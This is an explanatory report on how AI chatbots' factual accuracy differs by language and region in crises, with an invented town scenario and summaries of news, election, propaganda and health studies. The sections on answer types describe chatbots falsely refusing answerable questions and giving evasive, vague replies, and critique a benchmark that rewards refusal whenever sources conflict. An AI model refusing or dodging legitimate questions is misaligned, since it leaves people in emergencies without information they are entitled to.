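# Uneven factual reliability of AI models across languages in regional crises

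## What does it mean for a model to be less reliable in one language than another?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in dozens of languages, but not equally well. A chatbot that answers a question correctly in English can give an outdated figure, a polite refusal or a vague paragraph when asked in another language. Researchers have measured such gaps, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists among the limits of current systems their weaker performance in languages that are rarer in the training data. These gaps matter a great deal for crisis information, meaning the facts people need during a war, disaster, epidemic or political emergency: what happened, who is affected and what to do.

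Suppose a missile hits the market of Qasr Halim, an invented town in an Arabic-speaking country, on Tuesday evening. By noon on Wednesday the town's hospital has counted 14 dead. The army that fired the missile says it killed five fighters and nobody else. The south road, which leads to a larger hospital, was open at dawn, but the town council closed it at eleven after workers found an unexploded shell. At noon Salma, a resident who speaks Arabic and English, asks a chatbot how many people the strike killed and whether the south road is open. She asks in Arabic, then in English.

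### How a chatbot comes to an answer

Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that produce text after training on a very large amount of it. Developers first collect and clean this text, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples and predicts how each piece of text continues. Whenever a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model. Over weeks or months, the model learns grammar, style and a large stock of facts. The facts it can recall without looking anything up are called its parametric knowledge.

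The amount of text available for pre-training varies widely between languages. English is a high-resource language, meaning it has a great deal of digital text available for training. Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has little and is called a low-resource language. Pre-training also ends on some date, so a model that finished training in the spring contains no information about a strike in the autumn. At best it contains background information, such as that Qasr Halim exists and where its roads lead.

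In post-training, developers then shape the model's behaviour by training it further on selected examples, rewarding the answers that people prefer and penalising the others. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including how readily it declines questions and how often it adds caveats. A model can therefore decline to discuss a death toll that it could have found.

The product Salma opens on her phone is more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Web access allows retrieval, in which the chatbot searches for outside documents and answers from them. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may start a search by itself when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the question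 into one or more queries, sends them to a search provider, and may send narrower ones after reviewing the first results. The answer can include citations, which OpenAI warns may be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

For a strike that happened last night, the accuracy of an answer depends almost entirely on retrieval. If the system does not search, the model can only use knowledge from before the strike. If the system finds a message posted at dawn saying the road is open but misses the council's eleven o'clock notice that it is closed, Salma will read that the road is open.

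### Language, place and user

Salma is in Qasr Halim and asks a model about it in Arabic. If the answer is poor, the language, the subject or her location could be the reason, and the only way to find out is to change one and keep the others the same.

If she types the same question in English on the same phone, only the prompt language (the language of her question) changes. A language gap is a difference in performance on the same questions between two prompt languages. If she instead asks in Arabic about a strike on the national capital, where foreign news agencies have offices, only the place she asks about changes. A regional gap is a difference in performance between questions about different places. If her brother in Berlin sends her exact Arabic words about Qasr Halim, only the location of the person asking changes.

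That last change can alter the search. ChatGPT estimates a user's general location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and may pass the estimate on to search providers. In OpenAI's example, a user in the San Francisco area asks for good restaurants "near me" and the system searches for restaurants in San Francisco. If Salma asked about "the road near me" through a VPN, a service that routes her traffic through another country, the system might search in the wrong country. ChatGPT can also add details saved from earlier conversations to a query. Anyone measuring a language gap has to hold both the estimated location and the saved details constant.

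Tests do not always separate the effect of language from that of other factors. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six chatbots by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, took its questions from six regional services of BBC News. Language and region therefore varied together, with the Hindi questions coming from the BBC's Hindi coverage and the Turkish ones from its Turkish coverage. All the questions were sent from servers in the United States. A low score for one service is a real finding about the answers, but it could result from the language, the region, or the combination of either with the US server location.

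The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems produce inconsistent outputs even for identical inputs. If Salma gets a good answer in English and a bad one in Arabic, the difference may therefore be due to chance rather than language. A model's reliability is how often it answers well over many questions and repeated attempts.

### Correct, wrong, refused, evaded or hedged

Here is what Salma might read at noon, in either language.

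| Kind of answer | On the deaths | On the south road |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The town hospital has counted 14 dead. The army says it killed five fighters and no one else. | The council closed it at 11:00 because of an unexploded shell. |
| Wrong | The strike killed three people. | The road is open. |
| Refusal | I can't discuss casualties in an ongoing conflict. | I can't give travel advice for this area. |
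| Evasion | The region has seen years of violence, and civilians have suffered greatly. | Travellers should always plan their route with care. |
| Hedged | The hospital reported about 14 dead this morning. The number may rise, and the army disputes it. | It was open at dawn, but I found nothing newer. Ask the council before you leave. |

Her question has two parts, and each needs to be graded separately because a chatbot can get one right and fail on the other. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper by one team in a competition to detect evasive answers by American presidents, reports that the organisers likewise split compound interview questions into single ones before anyone labelled the replies.

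The wrong answer about the road is the most dangerous entry in the table, because it could send Salma towards an unexploded shell. That answer had been correct six hours earlier. The opposite error, saying that an open road is closed, would lead her to take a detour, which matters little unless she has an injured person in the car.

A refusal is an answer that declines to address the question. *MARO* (2026), an evaluation of question answering over Korean policy reports, uses the stricter term "clean refusal" for one that declines without supplying any substitute, and calls it a "false refusal" if the question was answerable. The refusals in the table are false in this sense, since both facts could be found. Salma loses time because of them, but she can see that she has learned nothing and can phone the council. A refusal that gives her the council's number is better. *Jagged Judges* (2026)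 calls this "helpful non-compliance" and places it one step short of declining with no help at all on its five-step scale of refusal.

The reason given for a refusal also matters. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals of harmful requests into those that give no reason and those that cite a lack of ability, the company's rules or the wrongness of the request. The same categories apply to harmless requests like Salma's. If the model says it has no access to current road reports, she knows to try another source, whereas a moral objection would imply that she is wrong to want to reach a hospital.

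Declining to answer is sometimes right. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back when they should, treats "I don't know" as the desired response to a question with no known answer. If nobody had inspected the south road since the strike, "open" would have been a guess, and "I don't know" would have been the best reply Salma could have received.

An evasion responds to the question without giving the information asked for, or denies that the event is known. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) defines dodging as ignoring the question and deflection as starting on topic and then making a different point. An answer can also be too general, like both evasions in the table. In the competition's scheme, all three count as "ambivalent", while declining to answer and claiming ignorance count as "clear non-reply". For chatbots, the scheme must also separate admitting ignorance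 from denying that an event is known. "I don't know whether there was a strike" admits ignorance and belongs with the refusals, while "There are no reports of a strike in Qasr Halim" is an evasion and also false. Salma heard the explosion and will not believe it, but her brother in Berlin might, and he might stop looking for information.

Evasion generally does more harm than refusal because it resembles an answer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave, calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a breach of honesty. It also asks Claude to make it clear when it is not helping, even if it doesn't say why.

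Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "I think" or "reports differ". *Jagged Judges* also counts caveats and opposing arguments as hedging. The value of hedging depends on whether the uncertainty is real. The hedged answer about the road is almost as useful as the correct one, because it gives the age of the information and names someone who can update it. "A strike may have taken place" would hedge a fact that nobody disputes, and a reader could take it for doubt about the victims. Too little hedging is also harmful, because guesses are then stated as facts.

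Accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, can be calculated over all questions or only over those the model attempts. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about Qasr Halim in each language. In English it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. In Arabic it gets 75 right and 5 wrong, and refuses 20. Over all questions, accuracy is 90% in English and 75% in Arabic. Over attempted questions only, it is still 90% in English but about 94% in Arabic (75 of 80). The first measure shows how often an Arabic speaker gets a correct answer, and the second shows how likely an answer is to be correct when she gets one. If the model had refused nothing in Arabic and made 25 errors, its accuracy over all questions would still be 75%, but the danger to her would be much greater.

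### Why crisis information is hard for any model

Some of these failures would occur in any language. CDAC Network, an alliance of organisations concerned with communication in emergencies, describes information in a crisis as fragmented, contested, time-sensitive and unevenly accessible in *The infrastructure of trust*. It sees a particular risk in the move from search engines to chatbots. A search engine shows several sources that a reader can compare, while a chatbot merges them into one reply, which can make an unresolved question look settled if it is worded confidently.

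A question's difficulty depends on the kind of fact it asks for. Event facts concern what happened, where and when, for example that a missile hit the market of Qasr Halim on Tuesday evening. Such a fact rarely changes once established, so the difficulty is finding it. Writers may spell the town's name in Latin letters as Qasr, Kasr or Gasr Halim, so a search for one spelling can miss reports that use another. There may also be few reports to find. ACLED (2020), an organisation that records political violence around the world, observes that some media, including international outlets, cover an attack only if enough people died. C4D's *Managing misinformation in a humanitarian context* adds that disasters damage communication infrastructure, and that media tend to report on survivors rather than for them, which leaves many people dependent on hearsay.

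The *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), argues instead that the challenge today is whether information is reliable, no longer whether it is available or accessible. That fits a large war with thousands of posts an hour much better than a small town with one hospital, one council and a broken phone mast.

Disputed facts are those on which the parties or sources disagree, typically who fired and how many people died. ACLED calls fatality figures "the most biased, and least accurate, part of any conflict report". Its own figures are estimates of reported deaths, which it does not independently verify. Good-faith counts can also differ because they include different kinds of deaths. According to ACLED, researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that 61,000 people died from all causes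 in Khartoum state during the first 14 months of Sudan's war, more than 26,000 of them from violence. The violent deaths alone exceeded ACLED's count for the whole country over the same period, because ACLED includes only deaths reported as the immediate result of a specific incident. If a chatbot gives a single death toll for Sudan without saying what it includes, the reader cannot tell which definition it uses.

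A good answer to a disputed question therefore names who reported what. Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm from military strikes, grades the evidence for each incident. A claim is "weak" if it comes from a single source, and "fair" if two or more credible sources report it and military action nearby is likely or confirmed. It is "confirmed" only when a specific belligerent accepts responsibility for the casualties. Airwars marks an incident as "contested" when sources make competing claims of responsibility. The Qasr Halim strike would start as weak, with the hospital as its only source, and could rise to fair, but not to confirmed while the army denies harming civilians.

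This is hard to reconcile with some tests of when a model should decline to answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) treats refusal as correct when the documents contradict each other, for example when a company's revenue appears as both $10 million and $12 million. That makes sense for accounts, where one figure must be a mistake. In a war, sources normally contradict each other, and a model that declined to answer whenever death tolls conflicted would withhold information Salma could use, such as that the hospital reports 14 dead and the army reports five.

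People in a crisis act on practical instructions. WACC's *What's AI doing to information airways in conflict and crises?* lists what they want to know: which areas are safe, where their relatives are, where to flee or find medical help, and how to get aid. The answers can expire within hours, and they often come from one local office that publishes in one language. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, treat urgency as something that a crisis message must keep in translation. "Leave now" and "consider leaving" may name the same road and destination, but a family that reads the second may still be packing when the shelling starts. An answer about the south road is correct only for a given hour, so a chatbot that reports it as open should also give the time of the report.

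## How much does factual accuracy differ by language and region?

The difference ranges from almost nothing to very large, depending on the model, the language and the kind of question. In a February 2026 test on same-day news, six chatbots with web search averaged 89–91% accuracy in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, but 79% in Hindi. In June 2026, six newer models gave complete and correct answers to 71% of questions about American elections when asked in English and 55% when asked the same questions in Spanish. On medical questions, the strongest models lose only a few percentage points in lower-resource languages, while small models that run without an internet connection can go from mostly right to mostly wrong.

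### Same-day news from six BBC services

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the news test, the audit that Stanford HAI summarised for general readers. From 9 to 22 February, the researchers collected the top fifteen articles a day from each of six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the chatbots under test, turned each service's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions a day, in the language of the articles. Six chatbots each answered the resulting 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers in total.

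Each question was about a specific detail, such as a figure, name or place, and had five options. The wrong options were plausible and close to the correct answer. Every chatbot used its own provider's web search because the events happened after its training.

The BBC's regional services write their own stories, so the six sets of questions differ. Researchers call such questions locally sourced, unlike parallel questions, which are one set translated into several languages.

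| Correct answers (%) | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 54.6 |
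| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 79.3 |

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, but the average scores in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of the English average. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 did slightly better in Arabic and Russian than in English. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a clearer advantage in English, scoring three to five points lower in each of those four languages and almost 14 points lower in Hindi.

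The choice of chatbot mattered as much as the language. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate in Hindi than GPT-5 was in English. Even without GPT-4o mini, the oldest and weakest of the six models, Stanford HAI puts the error rate at about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% in the other languages, so that model alone doesn't explain the Hindi deficit.

These figures overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because a list of options makes guessing easier. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues ran one day's questions twice, with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 71% without them. The ranking of the chatbots stayed the same, though GPT-4o mini lost 22 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro only 11. Three language models graded the free answers and agreed unanimously on 95% of them, but no human checked the grading.

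The loss also varied by language. GPT-5 dropped 32 points in Arabic, or eight fewer correct answers out of 25. One day of data is too little to conclude much from, but the drop makes the near-tie between Arabic and English less certain for open questions, which are the kind people type.

People's questions can also contain errors, particularly while rumours are spreading. Over four days, the researchers altered one fact in each of a set of English questions. In one, they wrote that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died, when it was his father, the civil-rights leader, who had died. The chatbots could choose a sixth option to reject the question. The four chatbots in this test had scored 88–96% on unaltered questions. With the false premises, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%, which is barely better than guessing.

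Claude flagged 78% of the false premises but still often failed to pick the right option. The test was only in English, so it doesn't measure a gap between languages. But the drops, which ranged from 26 to 69 points, are far larger than the 12-point gap between English and Hindi.

### What went wrong in the wrong answers

The six chatbots made 1,497 errors, which three language models sorted into eight types. All three assigned the same type to only 54.5% of the errors, so the share of each type is approximate.

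| Type of error | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The chatbot answered from a related source that gave different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | It had the right information but submitted a faulty answer |
| Inference override | 8.2% | It preferred its own reasoning to the source it had found |
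| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | It attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | It misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | It confused dates or gave old information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | It dropped a word that mattered, such as "proposed" |

Retrieval failure and source divergence together made up 71.5% of the errors. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always answered correctly. Outright retrieval failures tended to involve local details. In Hindi, many concerned village incidents, local administration, or remarks by people whom English-language media rarely cover.

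Some entries in the table are not factual mistakes. When asked which Indian government department houses the country's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 correctly named the Cabinet Secretariat but then submitted the letter of a different option. Source divergence is harder to judge, as a question about sailors shows.

On 9 February, the researchers asked the chatbots in Hindi what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language maritime reports give 10–12%, but for a different scope and period. The researchers marked GPT-5 wrong for choosing "ten percent" from the options. It had found a figure of about ten percent on an industry website and mentioned no other number.

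The model's answer contradicted the article, but it is less clear whether the answer was factually wrong, because the question didn't mention the BBC or define who counts as a working mariner. The test scores whether an answer agrees with a particular report, although any source supporting the same fact is acceptable. Nearly a third of all errors are of this type, compared with 38.5% in Hindi. Some of the Hindi gap may therefore consist of true statements from English sources that conflict with a Hindi source.

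That defence is weaker in a disaster. Floods hit the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir in late January, and on 17 February the chatbots answered a multiple-choice question in Arabic about how many residents the authorities had evacuated. BBC Arabic reported around 180,000, or about 70% of the city. GPT-5 cited a Ukrainian news site and an English-language one that both reported 50,000, which may have been an earlier count. Since 50,000 wasn't among the options, it chose 10,000. An aid worker who relied on the 50,000 figure would plan for less than a third of the evacuees.

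In both cases the chatbot answered a question in one language from sources in another. The citations suggest this is common. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other website, with 3.1% of citations. Aaj Tak, the most cited outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi, had 2.2%. Across the study, nine of the ten most cited websites were mainly in English.

Reliance on English sources can't be the whole explanation, however. Accuracy in Russian was 90%, even though English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations for Russian questions, against 2.2% for RBC, the most cited Russian-language outlet. A chatbot can answer accurately from English coverage that contains the same details as local-language coverage, but it makes errors when the English coverage gives different figures or doesn't exist.

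Citations also reflect legal arrangements. The BBC restricts automated access to its pages, and a company that respects this will cite the BBC less, however good its search. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never. Grok cited BBC News only twice a day in Hindi, compared with about eight or nine times a day in each of the other five languages. Since the chatbot and the publisher are the same in each case, the gap suggests that the Hindi pages are harder to find.

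### Were the Hindi questions simply harder?

The Hindi questions were somewhat harder, because BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on these topics in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic, the Hindi deficit shrank but did not disappear. On education, for example, Hindi still trailed the other five services. They conclude that the mix of articles contributes to the gap but that language and indexing cause most of it.

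The run without web search provides a stronger argument. Switching off search cut accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%, compared with 20% for pure guessing. The loss was smallest in Hindi of all six languages. GPT-5 lost only 15 points there and still answered about 60% correctly, roughly its score in English without search. If the Hindi questions were harder in general, or if GPT-5 understood Hindi badly, it should have scored lower in Hindi than in English with search off, but the gap appeared when search was on.

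This doesn't rule out every difference in difficulty. A question about an accident in a small town may be easy to guess from five options but hard to look up. Comparing stories on the same topic doesn't remove that problem, since one education story may concern a national exam and another a village school. Asking the Hindi questions again in English translation would have separated the effect of language from that of the subject's obscurity, but the study didn't do this. The queries were also sent from US servers, which could have pushed the search towards English pages.

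The 79% measures how well six chatbots, searching from America, found the details of stories that BBC Hindi chose to cover. It is a poor estimate of accuracy in Hindi in general. Accuracy would probably be lower for stories from a district newspaper, because the BBC is an unusually prominent source.

Newer models have since superseded the six in this test. Evidence on some of their successors comes from other tests, with other questions.

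### The same questions in English and Spanish

In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested six models on questions about voting in ten American states for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, all with web search. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, such as how to vote by mail, and 5 that assumed a misleading claim about fraud or security. They asked every question in English and in Spanish, with the user's apparent location set to the state in question. This gives a cleaner measure of the language gap, because the prompt language changed while the state and the user's location stayed the same.

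On the ordinary questions, the share of complete and correct answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. All six models did worse in Spanish, but the size of the drop varied widely: GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, while Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, second best in English at 84%, lost more than 20 points. Its predecessor had performed the most evenly across the six BBC services four months earlier, so even performance on one task and set of languages doesn't guarantee it on another.

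About 64% of the Spanish shortfall came from answers that were correct at their core but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot without identification. Spanish answers were no shorter than English ones, but they included less of the information that mattered. Outdated or false answers were also more common in Spanish, at 18% compared with 12% in English.

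Omissions are often a minor fault in answers about general knowledge, but they can make practical instructions useless. If Salma learns that the south road is closed but not that the council has opened a detour, she still can't reach the hospital, even though everything in the answer is true.

When a chatbot cited no source, perhaps because it had not searched, only a third of its answers were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. When the chatbots did cite sources, they used a similar mix in both languages.

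The gap nearly disappeared on the misleading questions, where the models rejected the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. The claims came from well-known controversies and journalists had debunked them many times. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for new or local rumours.

The study has several weaknesses. The researchers asked each model each question only once per language. They reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the public apps. They picked states with changing or disputed rules, so the overall scores are probably worse than a national average. Whether an answer counted as "complete" also depended on what the graders thought a voter ought to know, though they rechecked the English and Spanish answers that differed most.

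In 2024, researchers asked five models the same 25 election questions in English and Spanish, according to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*. More than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones, Fortune (2024) reported. The questions and grading rules differ too much for a direct comparison with 2026, but outright errors appear to have become much rarer, while Spanish answers appear to have remained less accurate than English ones.

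American election rules are written mainly in English, so in this test the source language is English and the target language is Spanish. The source language may matter as much as the quality of a model's Spanish. In medicine, *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compares 56 models on datasets first written in different languages. On datasets first written in English, models did significantly worse in most other languages, including high-resource ones. The differences among high-resource languages were notably smaller when the original was in Spanish. Part of English's apparent advantage may therefore come from writing the test in English.

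### False claims in Mandarin, and about Taiwan

Election myths are a mild case, because reliable corrections exist in both English and Spanish. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on false claims in languages where state media have more influence. In NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025), ten chatbots failed on 55% of prompts in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. English was in the middle, nine points worse than French.

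NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts both false claims and non-responses as failures, so a refusal counts the same as repeated propaganda. Because the prompts all concern falsehoods already in circulation, a 55% failure rate in Russian doesn't mean that 55% of ordinary answers in Russian are false. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI companies as a remedy for the problem it measures. The models tested date from early 2025.

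A newer NewsGuard audit counts false claims separately and allows a comparison between places. In July 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested eleven chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, five about Taiwan and five about the West. Given prompts like those an ordinary user might write, the chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin ones.

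| Answers repeating a false claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the West | 15% | 25% |
| Claims about Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

The regional gap in this table is wider than the language gap. Asking about Taiwan instead of the West raised the rate of false claims by 18 points in English and 13 in Mandarin, while switching from English to Mandarin raised it by 10 points for the West and 5 for Taiwan. English questions about Taiwan were more likely to produce a false claim than Mandarin questions about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media fill the search results.

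One of the claims was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. The assistant from the French company Mistral found no credible evidence of this when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin it confirmed the petition and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency.

Each topic has only five claims, so one unusually persuasive falsehood could shift a whole row of the table. The results for individual chatbots are weaker still, because each gave only 20 ordinary answers per language. Meta AI's rise from 10% to 25%, which NewsGuard presents as the biggest gap, amounts to three answers. Three chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did worse in English than in Mandarin.

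Measured accuracy also depends on which claims are tested. In August 2026, NPR and two NewsGuard researchers asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

### Fifteen countries, graded by experts

Most questions about a country don't involve planted falsehoods. For these, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of places in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*. In 2025 they asked the free versions of eight chatbots to describe sensitive topics in 15 countries, such as elections in Egypt, caste in India and the health service in Britain. One group of experts wrote a short reference text on each topic, and a second group scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 for neutrality,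 factuality, balance and tone.

Overall averages were above 4.1 for the United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt, and at or just below 3.9 for Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico. On factuality alone, Brazil and Egypt, neither of them a rich country, came first with 4.38, while Mexico, Romania and Colombia scored around 3.8. Dragomir and colleagues attribute part of Egypt's result to decades of human-rights reporting on the persecution of gay and transgender people there, which gave the chatbots plenty to draw on. Documentation is less accessible for the conflict in West Papua, a region of Indonesia, and the chatbots tended to write of "long-standing tensions" without mentioning the allegations against security forces that are common in local and specialist reports.

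The chatbots' answers on better-known subjects were similarly thin. On Romania's hospitals, the chatbots correctly described low spending and staff shortages but largely left out the series of deadly hospital fires that dominates domestic debate. They were better at explaining how an institution is supposed to work than at reporting what had gone wrong in it.

The differences between countries are small, about half a point, and hard to interpret because each country had its own topics and experts on Indonesia may be stricter than experts on Spain. The gap between the best and worst chatbots was about twice as large, from 4.59 for Grok to 3.63 for Meta AI. The evaluators wrote prompts in English and in local languages, but the published scores combine the two, so the study provides evidence of a regional gap but not of a language gap.

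### Health questions

Epidemics are different because much of the knowledge people need is well established. The treatment for malaria doesn't change overnight as a death toll does. One might expect language to affect accuracy less here, and for the strongest models that now seems largely true.

Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, asked four older models 426 health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. GPT-4o, one of the four, split every answer into parts and compared each part with its English counterpart. Depending on the model and language, the short direct answer differed from the English one in 15–38% of cases, and the passages on guidelines and evidence differed in 38–78%. One model described three to four cups of coffee a day as moderate in English, but one to two cups in Chinese.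 The English answer to another question said there was no proof that glacier milk powder helps a hangover, while the Turkish answer said it could.

These rates measure inconsistency, not error. Two answers can differ because one or both are wrong, or because one omits a passage the other includes. Schlicht and colleagues did not check which answer was correct, and GPT-4o's labels agreed only moderately with human labels in German.

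*HealMed* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 medical questions and tasks in nine languages, measures accuracy and covers newer models. Two medical experts reviewed every translation. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other proprietary models scored between 1.9 and 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six higher-resource languages. Accuracy varied much more between languages for models with freely available weights, which organisations can run themselves. One of these, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 26.8 points lower in the same three languages.

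As with the BBC questions, grouping the languages hides large differences between them. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, about the same as the drop in Japanese and Chinese, but 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Accuracy can also be lower in languages that are not low-resource. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) reports less accurate diagnoses in French than in English.

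Translation can distort such results. When experts' corrections replaced the raw machine translations in *HealMed*, scores moved up or down by an average of 4 to 6 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. These shifts are as large as the best models' entire gap between languages. A three-point gap in a test that relies on unchecked machine translation may therefore come entirely from the translation.

A small study of health questions in Nigeria shows the starkest contrast between strong and weak models. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment, which would risk a drug-resistant infection. Two Hausa speakers graded the answers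 against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for actively harmful.

Five small models that run offline on ordinary computers averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. Two of them had extra medical training, which didn't help in Hausa, and one general-purpose model sometimes replied in Swahili. A much larger model from Google scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and gave no harmful answer in either language.

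The exact scores mean little because there were only 128 answers, and the large model's results are incomplete because some requests failed. The graders also disagreed about harm, mainly over whether a garbled reply to an emergency counts as harmful. Depending on how Gabriel and colleagues settled those cases, 25% or 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful. The difference between the small models and the large one is too big for these problems to explain, and both graders found it independently. The large model evidently handled Hausa well, but it needs an internet connection, which many clinics and households in the region have only some of the time.

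## Do chatbots describe the same war differently in different languages?

Chatbots do describe the same war differently in different languages, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the chatbot, and nearly all the recent evidence comes from Russia's war against Ukraine. In the first large measurement, *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, how many people had died in particular Israeli and Turkish airstrikes. In both conflicts, its estimates were lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people under attack.

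### Death tolls from GPT-3.5

The two researchers randomly selected 50 Israeli strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish strikes on Kurds from an Uppsala Conflict Data Program dataset of individual acts of organised violence, recorded by date and place. They included the attacker, date and location in each question. For example, they asked how many people had died in the Israeli strike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014.

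One GPT-3.5 session translated the question into Hebrew or Arabic, or into Turkish or Kurmanji, the northern form of Kurdish. A new session answered in that language, and the researchers repeated this step 50 times per question because the answers varied. Another session translated the answers into English, and the researchers extracted the figures by hand. Native speakers checked a random sample. GPT-3.5 had no web access, so every figure came from what it had learned in training.

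The instructions also told the model to act as an expert in quantitative military history. Without that role, too many answers contained no exact figure, so an ordinary user in 2023 would probably have received vague answers more often than the study suggests.

GPT-3.5's death estimates were 34 ± 11% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 ± 12% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. These percentages are the gap divided by the average of the two estimates. For example, estimates of 117 deaths in Arabic and 83 in Hebrew would differ by 34% on this scale, although 83 is only 29% below 117.

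The percentages leave out answers in which GPT-3.5 denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. Steinert and Kazenwadel counted 50 such answers in Hebrew versus 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish versus none in Kurdish. Counting each one as a report of zero deaths would have raised the average gap above 50%. Some of the answers that described a different event reversed the roles of the two sides. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes on Kurdish targets, the model often described 13 Turks who had died in a cave. The Kurdish militant group PKK had killed 13 Turkish captives in a cave in February 2021.

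The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern. Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Arabic, and Turkish has far more than Kurmanji, yet the attacker's language produced the lower figure both times.

The descriptions also differed when the researchers asked more openly what had happened in each strike. Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as Hebrew ones, and mentioned children being killed six times as often. The word "terrorist" appeared more than six times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic. In the other conflict, Kurdish answers mentioned children being killed ten times as often as Turkish ones, but "terrorist" was only 8% more common in Turkish.

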